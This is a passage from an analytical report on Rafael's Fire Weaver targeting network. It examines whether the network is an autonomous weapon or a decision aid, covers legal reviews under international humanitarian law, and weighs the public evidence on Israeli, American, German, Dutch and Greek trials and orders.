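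Lawyers have also treated Iron Dome and Fire Weaver differently. *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) calls Iron Dome the most successful example of an "intelligent defense system", a category that international law does not directly address. *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (Mimran and Dahan, 2024) lists Iron Dome among defensive systems and Fire Weaver among tools for intelligence, targeting and munitions.

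The comparison with Iron Dome supports automatic pairing, because both it and Fire Weaver have to match a limited number of weapons to targets quickly, and computers are good at that. But Iron Dome never has to decide that a person is a target, so the comparison doesn't support letting a computer make that decision.

### Decision aid or autonomous weapon

The first legal question about Fire Weaver is whether it is an autonomous weapon system or a decision-support system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. It defines a decision-support system as one that gives information to a person who then decides. The report adds that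 the same equipment can be either. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does.

Fire Weaver, as Olanski described it in 2018, is a similar case. If a soldier marks the man at the window and an officer approves the shot, the software is a decision aid. If recognition software marks him and the system fires under preset conditions, no human has chosen that target, and the arrangement fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. In an intermediate case, a soldier marks the man and the software then selects a weapon and fires it, so a human has chosen the target but nobody reconsiders the choice before the shot.

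Mei Ching Liu of RSIS argues that the design suggests Fire Weaver can engage targets autonomously, even though an IDF statement implied that humans are in the loop. She also objects to how it joins the "target" and "engage" steps of the kill chain. In the procedure she describes, people other than the weapon's operators check the law and the expected civilian harm in the "target" step, and the operators "engage" only after those people approve. She thinks Fire Weaver has removed this "firewall".

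Liu's worry about the firewall is reasonable, but how far it applies depends on the engagement. A tank gunner who sees an enemy aiming at him has always judged the target and fired at it himself. An army would normally expect a separate check before a distant launcher fires a missile, and a fast link could remove that check. If the battalion command post really reviews each case, as Rafael says, part of the firewall remains. Liu's claim about autonomy is weaker, because much of what she cites is the automatic choice of a weapon, not a target. Mimran cites her article but still lists Fire Weaver as a decision-support system.

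Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can turn a decision aid into a "de facto" autonomous weapon whose operator passively approves what it recommends. Connecting the aid directly to a weapon adds to the danger because there are fewer steps between a wrong output and the harm.

Fire Weaver's three approvals may protect less than they seem to. The gunner may assume that the command post has checked who the target is, while the command post may assume that the squad could see him clearly. No public test shows how often crews reject a wrong target when its symbol is already in their sight.

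### Can a target room act within seconds?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is not civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the rule is probably also part of customary law, according to Wolf (2025) in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*.

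Mimran and Dahan argue that whenever the IDF uses AI in targeting, another authority in the chain of command should approve the target separately, and legal advisers and other experts should examine it in a "target room". They write that this should apply "without exceptions". Mimran repeats in 2026 that a commander makes the final decision in such a room, with advisers who include lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers.

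No such group can assemble, look at a picture and discuss it within 17 seconds, or even 40. Mimran writes that the IDF confines its AI to the early, intelligence-gathering phase of targeting, and that legal review comes later. That can be true of slower systems such as Gospel and Lavender, but Fire Weaver works at the end of the process, just before the shot. Either its urgent targets are an exception to this practice, or the lawyers must approve in advance the rules of engagement and the zones that go into the software.

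Advance review is useful, but it covers only part of the duty to verify targets. Wolf divides verification into stages. Someone first decides that a class of people is a lawful target, and someone later has to establish that a particular person belongs to it. He argues that the duty applies at every stage, since otherwise careless identification could undo a careful legal decision. For example, a lawyer can decide in advance that fighters carrying anti-tank launchers are lawful targets, but someone still has to establish later that the object on a particular man's shoulder is a launcher.

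The law sets no minimum time for answering this question. "Feasible" means practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations, and Wolf counts slower operations as a military disadvantage. Another ten seconds of watching may not be feasible if the man is about to fire at the squad, but it probably is if he is just standing there. A single minimum time for all engagements would ignore this difference.

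Verification is also separate from proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that decision-support systems may reduce this judgement to a calculation. The warning applies to Fire Weaver if collateral damage is one number among several, as Olanski's phrase "weighting calculation" suggests. In that case, somebody has to decide before the battle how much civilian harm to accept for a better chance of a hit, without knowing who will be at the target.

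Mimran also wants commanders to understand the system. In his 2026 article, he names Fire Weaver as an example of software whose way of identifying risks may be hard to evaluate if the army does not train commanders properly. He wants them to know what data it uses, how it weights the data and where it is vulnerable, and to practise spotting odd behaviour in simulations. iHLS reported that the soldiers in the US trial had half a day's training and found the system intuitive. Ease of use is an advantage under fire, but it does not provide the understanding Mimran has in mind and may make people less inclined to question the system's proposals.

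Gerald Mako is more critical of Israeli weapon design in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (September 2026). He examined three families of loitering munitions, including Rafael's L-Spike, and found that they leave the legal judgement almost entirely to the operator in real time. The operator can watch the video and abort, but has few technical safeguards to fall back on when decisions are rushed, links are jammed and the fighting is in a dense city.

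Mako does not discuss Fire Weaver, and his criticism fits it only in part. Keep-out zones and safety distances are technical limits of the kind he finds missing, provided that soldiers cannot easily switch them off. They protect places and friendly troops, but Rafael has described nothing that distinguishes fighters from civilians independently of the soldier and the recognition software. Mako also points out that one army's training and oversight do not automatically come with a weapon when another army buys it.

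### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Mimran and Dahan think Fire Weaver needs such a review, whether or not it is autonomous, because "means of warfare" is a broad term that includes equipment used to facilitate military operations. Liu thinks Fire Weaver is a more straightforward case than Gospel or Lavender, since it could count as part of a weapon system. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross also holds that decision-support software integrated into weapon platforms needs review. Rafael itself described Fire Weaver as a weapon system to distinguish it from command software, which makes it hard to argue that it needs no review.

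Article 36 does not bind Israel, and authors disagree on whether it reviews weapons anyway. Liu writes that Israel has done so voluntarily, though she does not know whether the reviews covered its AI systems. According to Mako, Israel conducts similar reviews as domestic practice. But Mimran, a former legal adviser in Israel's justice ministry, writes that the United States, "unlike Israel", has used review procedures without joining the protocol. They may mean different things by a review, such as a formal procedure or ordinary legal advice during development.

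Neither Israel nor Rafael has published a review of Fire Weaver. A foreign buyer that has joined the protocol must carry out its own review. It would have to examine each firing mode it intends to use, because a review of the version with human approval would not cover a version that fires under preset conditions.

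## Trials, Israeli adoption and interest abroad

Israel and Greece have ordered Fire Weaver. American soldiers have tried it, Germany's procurement office has included it in a study, and, according to Rafael, Dutch forces have shown interest. The table gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports for each country, since a demonstration does not commit an army to buying the system and an order does not prove that soldiers have it.

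| Country | Furthest stage | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Order (2020); fielding planned but unconfirmed | The defence ministry and Rafael |
| Greece | Order (2023), as part of a missile package | Rafael and the maker of the package's drones |
| United States | Demonstration (2021) | Rafael |
| Germany | Demonstration (announced 2021) | Rafael |
| Netherlands | Interest (2021); demonstrations planned for 2022 | Rafael |

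### The Israeli purchase

Israel's defence ministry announced the purchase of Fire Weaver on 3 February 2020. The system would serve the ground forces' divisions and become operational "in the coming year", according to the press release in EDR Magazine. The release did not include a price or the number of units.

Other accounts gave different dates for Fire Weaver's entry into service. Cranny-Evans wrote in *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system* that it would go to armoured brigades and become operational in 2020. A Rafael representative had told a London conference that January that "at least one" armoured brigade would get it. Defense Update expected the first brigade to have it in 2022, after the two years of full-scale development, and said it would eventually become the standard link between all the IDF's sensors and weapons. In January 2022, a Rafael spokesperson told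 Savage (2022) of Janes that the IDF would field it across five brigades in about a year, or early 2023.

Defense Update's date is more believable than the press release's, because a system that still needs two years of development is unlikely to be in regular service within one. Both dates could be right if "operational" in the press release referred to a first trial unit. The five brigades may have been a second stage after the first brigade, or the whole plan may have been delayed.

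In September 2021, nineteen months after the purchase, a Rafael press release in ASDNews listed Israel's ground forces, along with the American and German armies, among those that had "assessed" Fire Weaver. That wording does not suggest the system was in everyday use. Lappin (2021) had reported that April that many of the products in Rafael's concept for the future infantry soldier were entering service with the IDF. The concept includes the binoculars that connect a soldier to Fire Weaver, but "many" may not include them.

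No English-language report up to late 2026 seems to confirm that a brigade received the system. This is only weak evidence that none did, because armies do not always announce such deliveries and the Hebrew press may have covered one under the system's local name, "smart trigger".

### The claim of use in Gaza

If the IDF kept to the last schedule, five brigades had Fire Weaver about nine months before the Gaza war began in October 2023, and some of them would probably have taken it into Gaza. But the schedule had already slipped by about two years since the first announcement. If it slipped by another year, the brigades didn't have the system when the war started, though they could still have received it during the fighting.

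The claim that the IDF used Fire Weaver comes from Mei Ching Liu's 2024 commentary for RSIS. Liu first writes that the IDF "is alleged" to have used at least eight AI decision-support systems in Gaza, including Fire Weaver. In the next paragraph she states this as fact, listing Fire Weaver among several systems "that were also used for targeting". She names no unit, date or strike involving Fire Weaver. By contrast, she names the 2021 operation in which the IDF first used Gospel.

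In a 2026 article in *JUSTICE*, Mimran lists Fire Weaver among the IDF's decision-support systems, but he cites only Liu for this, so the article isn't an independent source. Two pages later he discusses what could go wrong "if systems like the Fire Weaver system are deployed by the IDF" without proper training for commanders. The "if" may refer to the missing training rather than the deployment, so the passage doesn't deny that the IDF has deployed the system. Mimran is better placed than most to know, since he advised the head of the IDF's southern command on operational law as a reservist, but he may not be free to say.

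There is some circumstantial evidence that Israeli troops used Fire Weaver in Gaza. Globes' *Innovative systems aid Israeli ground forces in Gaza*, published after a hundred days of fighting, called the conflict the first digital war and described an unusual number of new technologies for ground troops, with DDR&D leading the work. DDR&D also helped develop Fire Weaver, so its use would be consistent with that account. But DDR&D has many projects, so its involvement does not establish that troops had Fire Weaver.

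Only the purchase is therefore documented. A soldier's account, a photograph of the terminal in a command post or an official statement naming a unit would be evidence of use. Without such evidence, nobody can attribute a particular strike in Gaza to Fire Weaver, whether to credit the system with saving soldiers or to blame it for killing civilians. Liu may well be right that the IDF used it, and the lack of detail supports her call for more disclosure.

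### The American experiment

The US Army tried Fire Weaver in January 2021 at Fort Benning, Georgia, during the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment, an event for testing new infantry technology. The fullest account is DefenseMirror's *U.S. Army Assesses Rafael's AI-Enabled Fire Weaver Sensor-to-Shooter System* (2021), which closely follows Rafael's statement. The Army supplied an assessment team and a platoon of combat veterans and junior soldiers from its experimental force. After half a day's training, they ran the sensors and weapons themselves and engaged multiple targets. They then explained the system to senior officers from several Army commands.

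Rafael gives no figures to support its claim that the platoon achieved in seconds what would traditionally take minutes. Its statement does not mention a second platoon doing the same task by radio, so "traditionally" seems to refer to general experience rather than anything the assessors timed. The exercise that Olanski described in Israel in 2018 at least compared battalions with and without the system.

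A platoon trial is also a limited test of the software that chooses weapons. With only two or three weapons available, a good sergeant can usually see which one should fire, so the computer adds little. Its advantage should grow with the number of weapons and targets, so a fair test would need a company or a battalion. A platoon is large enough to test whether soldiers can learn the controls quickly and find the symbols in their sights useful. The reported results were positive on both points, though the soldiers' comments were released through Rafael.

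Munoz attributes the account in *US Army assesses AI-enabled sensor-to-shooter system* to Rafael's statement. Neither he nor DefenseMirror quotes any finding by the Army's own assessment team. The team presumably wrote a report, which would be better evidence than all the press coverage.

Rafael added that senior Army leaders had discussed including Fire Weaver in later events, among them the 2022 edition of the same experiment and Project Convergence 22, a much larger exercise in connecting sensors and weapons. A year after the trial, Rafael told Savage only that it intended to demonstrate the system to US forces. There is no public sign of an American order.

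### The German study and the European partners

Germany's involvement began with the German army's "Glass Battlefield" study, which Rafael usually calls "Transparent Battlefield". In December 2019 EDR Magazine reported that Rafael and the information technology company Atos had won the tender to carry out the study for BAAINBw, the procurement office of the German armed forces. The study was meant to combine data from drones and ground vehicles into a live three-dimensional picture of an operation.

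Rafael announced in January 2021 that it had finished the second phase with a demonstration at Paderborn. According to Lye, Rafael's BNET radios carried live traffic from a Pegasus drone and from Fire Weaver. He calls both this and the American experiment successful trials, but they tested different things. Soldiers engaged targets at Fort Benning, while the account of Paderborn mentions only data moving across a network. Fire Weaver needs that data to move, but this does not show whether the software picks good weapons or whether crews fire at the right window.

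Yoav Wermuth, a Rafael vice-president, then described what "integration of these systems into the Bundeswehr" will change, as if the decision had been made. A study contract does not oblige the army to buy anything, and no German order for Fire Weaver is public.

Dynamit Nobel Defence, a German company that makes shoulder-fired anti-tank weapons and protection for armoured vehicles, sells Fire Weaver and BNET under its brand DND Digital. On its product page, the company calls Fire Weaver "market-available", which means that a customer could order it without paying for development first, but it names no customer there.

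Dynamit Nobel Defence describes Fire Weaver slightly differently from Rafael. Its 2021 brochure says the algorithms find the ideal weapon for each target, down to the individual soldier, and make proposals to the people who direct the fire. Elsewhere the company calls Fire Weaver a "sensor-to-decider" network, which puts a person at the end of the chain instead of the weapon in "sensor-to-shooter". The wording may have been chosen for German customers more than to describe a difference in the software.

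The brochure also goes further than Rafael's descriptions by claiming that image recognition can identify friendly and enemy forces from both the ground and the air. It does not say whether this covers only tanks of a known type or also fighters in ordinary clothes, who are much harder to identify.

Dynamit Nobel Defence wrote in its 2024 annual accounts, *Jahresabschluss fuer das Geschaeftsjahr 2024*, that its digital products were attracting attention at home and abroad and becoming more important. The same accounts report a follow-up order for protection on the Puma infantry fighting vehicle. Attention does not amount to orders, and some of it may be for the radios, which are also part of the digital line.

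Rafael's agreement with Safran Vectronix on a target locator was a memorandum of understanding, not a sale, and no army was a party to it. If the two companies carried it out, an army that already owns the locator would not have to replace it.

### Dutch interest

The evidence of Dutch interest comes from the Rafael spokesperson, who told Savage in January 2022 that Dutch forces had expressed "considerable interest" at DSEI 2021, an arms fair in London, and had attended the "Transparent Battlefield" event. The spokesperson said Rafael would demonstrate Fire Weaver to the Netherlands' special operations forces and Marine Corps during 2022. The spokesperson also mentioned a planned demonstration in an Asian country that Rafael would not name.

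No public record shows whether the Dutch demonstrations took place. The Dutch side does not seem to have commented on its interest, and a supplier has a strong incentive to describe even an informal conversation at a trade fair as considerable interest.

The Netherlands has certainly bought missiles from Rafael. Its marines and army have used the company's Spike anti-tank missile for more than twenty years and have over 200 launchers. In July 2024, officials at the Dutch Ministry of Defence advised replacing those launchers with a newer Rafael model, which has better optics and lets the Spike LR2 missile reach 5,000 metres. They estimated the cost at between €50 million and €250 million. State secretary Gijs Tuinman informed parliament that September, according to Fiorenza's *Netherlands procures long-range anti-tank missiles*. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's contract notice *Spare Parts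 Spike LR2* (2026) records a further direct award to Rafael on 12 February 2026.

None of these three documents mentions Fire Weaver. The purchases are easy to confuse with it because the company is the same, the Marine Corps is among the users, and Rafael builds a Fire Weaver interface into the Spike family. New Spike launchers would probably make it easier for the Dutch army to add the network. But the officials justified the launchers by their range, delivery times and ability to fire the missiles already in stock, and did not cite connecting them to a targeting network.

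The government has also named some of the Israeli equipment its forces depend on. The Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a cabinet letter to the lower house, mentions air defence for ships, rocket artillery and self-protection equipment for aircraft and helicopters. It does not mention Fire Weaver, but it gives these items only as examples.

The ministry could make a small purchase without disclosing it. *Vragen van het lid Piri (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister en Staatssecretaris* (Piri and Tuinman, 2026) records a member of parliament's questions about Smash, an Israeli aiming device for shooting down small drones, and the state secretary's answers. Tuinman, the state secretary, confirmed that the ministry had bought a few Smash devices to experiment with and had not told parliament, because they cost less than €2 million and the rules did not require it. He added that the ministry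 now generally withholds delivery dates, numbers and costs, and names a supplier only if the company agrees. An experimental set of Fire Weaver equipment for one marine unit could fall under the same rules.

His answers also point to the Dutch review of new weapons under international law. In 2021 the advisory committee gave a binding opinion on Smash that limits how soldiers may use it, and published the opinion online. It reviewed Smash even though Smash is an aiming device, not a weapon. Fire Weaver would raise harder questions than an anti-drone sight, so the committee would presumably have to examine it before Dutch troops could use it in combat. An opinion on Fire Weaver would be much stronger evidence of Dutch plans than anything Rafael says at a conference.

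Politically, an order would be harder now than in 2022. The ministry prefers Dutch and European suppliers, and for each purchase from Israel it considers whether the equipment is essential and whether an alternative is available in time. Parliament has voted to reduce the country's dependence on Israeli weapons. Van Baarle (2026), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle*, went further and asked the government to sign no new contracts with Israeli arms companies. Spare parts for a missile already in service meet the ministry's criteria easily, but a new targeting network would be harder to justify because it would create a new dependence and European companies could offer to build one.

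### The Greek order

Greece is the clearest case of a foreign sale, although the main announcements were about missiles. On 29 March 2023, its government council for foreign affairs and defence approved buying Spike NLOS systems for all three services. Petrou (2023) reported that the army's share was 17 systems with 340 missiles, for €270 million. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *370 million Euro GTG Defense Exports Agreement* puts the whole deal at €370 million and includes comments from Rafael's chief executive on what Spike missiles will do for the Greek army.

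Aeronautics, the drone maker that Rafael partly owns, revealed Fire Weaver's part in the deal. Its Orbiter 3 drones find and identify the targets, and Fire Weaver links the drones to the missiles, according to Israel Defense's *Aeronautics to supply Greece with dozens of advanced Orbiter 3 tactical UAV*. Shephard's *Greece gets new Israeli Orbiter 3 drones under Spike deal* noted that Rafael's announcement had not mentioned the drones. Valpolini then got the details from Rafael at an arms fair in Athens that May, and called Fire Weaver the "brain" of the package.

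All three call it a C4I system, a label Rafael had firmly rejected in Israel. The label is nearly accurate in Greece, because Fire Weaver runs a self-contained missile force there instead of sitting on top of a mixed army's existing software.

The basic unit is a platoon with two launcher vehicles, each carrying ten missiles, and a third vehicle with two drones. The contract covers 34 launchers and 17 drone kits, enough for 17 platoons, which explains why Petrou counts 17 systems. The 340 missiles he gives would fill every launcher once. Valpolini gives 12 launchers per battalion, but his figures of three platoons per company and three companies per battalion make 18. A battalion of 18 launchers also fits his remark that one battalion will be a platoon short, since two full battalions would need 18 platoons.

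Choosing a weapon is simpler for the software in Greece than in the IDF because every launcher in a Greek platoon fires the same missile. The choice depends mostly on each launcher's position, how many missiles it has left and whether its crew is free. Valpolini understood that the first version would not let one launcher hand a target to another or fire missiles in volleys. Greece also has Spike missiles on attack helicopters and boats, and the choice would become more complex if the army later connected those to Fire Weaver.

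Rafael's manager for the Greek project, speaking before Greece had the equipment, predicted that the time from sensor to shooter would fall from around 30 minutes with separate systems to two or three minutes. In 2020 a Rafael representative had told Cranny-Evans that the sequence in which the sensor and weapon operators agree to fire takes five seconds, and the Elyakim figures were 17 and 40 seconds. These numbers measure different things. A drone takes longer to search an island coast for a landing craft than a soldier takes to mark a window, and the old method was slower too. The Greek figure probably covers only the time up to launch, because at the illustrative speed of 150 metres a second used earlier for a Spike, a missile would need about three and a half minutes to cover its full range of 32 kilometres.

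Valpolini also writes that the whole loop can work "in a totally autonomous mode", but does not say whether the Greek army plans to use it. Operators can redirect the missile in flight, so at long range they would still have several minutes to correct a mistake if they were watching. Greece has joined Additional Protocol I, so its legal review would have to cover the autonomous mode if the army wants to use it.

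Deliveries were due to start in late 2024, 18 months after signature, and to last three years. Arabian Defence's *Rafael Unveils Integrated Defense Capabilities at DEFEA 2025* (2025) described the package as "recently acquired" by the Greek defence ministry, which could mean the first vehicles had arrived or only that the contract was fairly new. If the schedule has held, Greek units should have had their first launchers for about two years and will receive the last in 2027.
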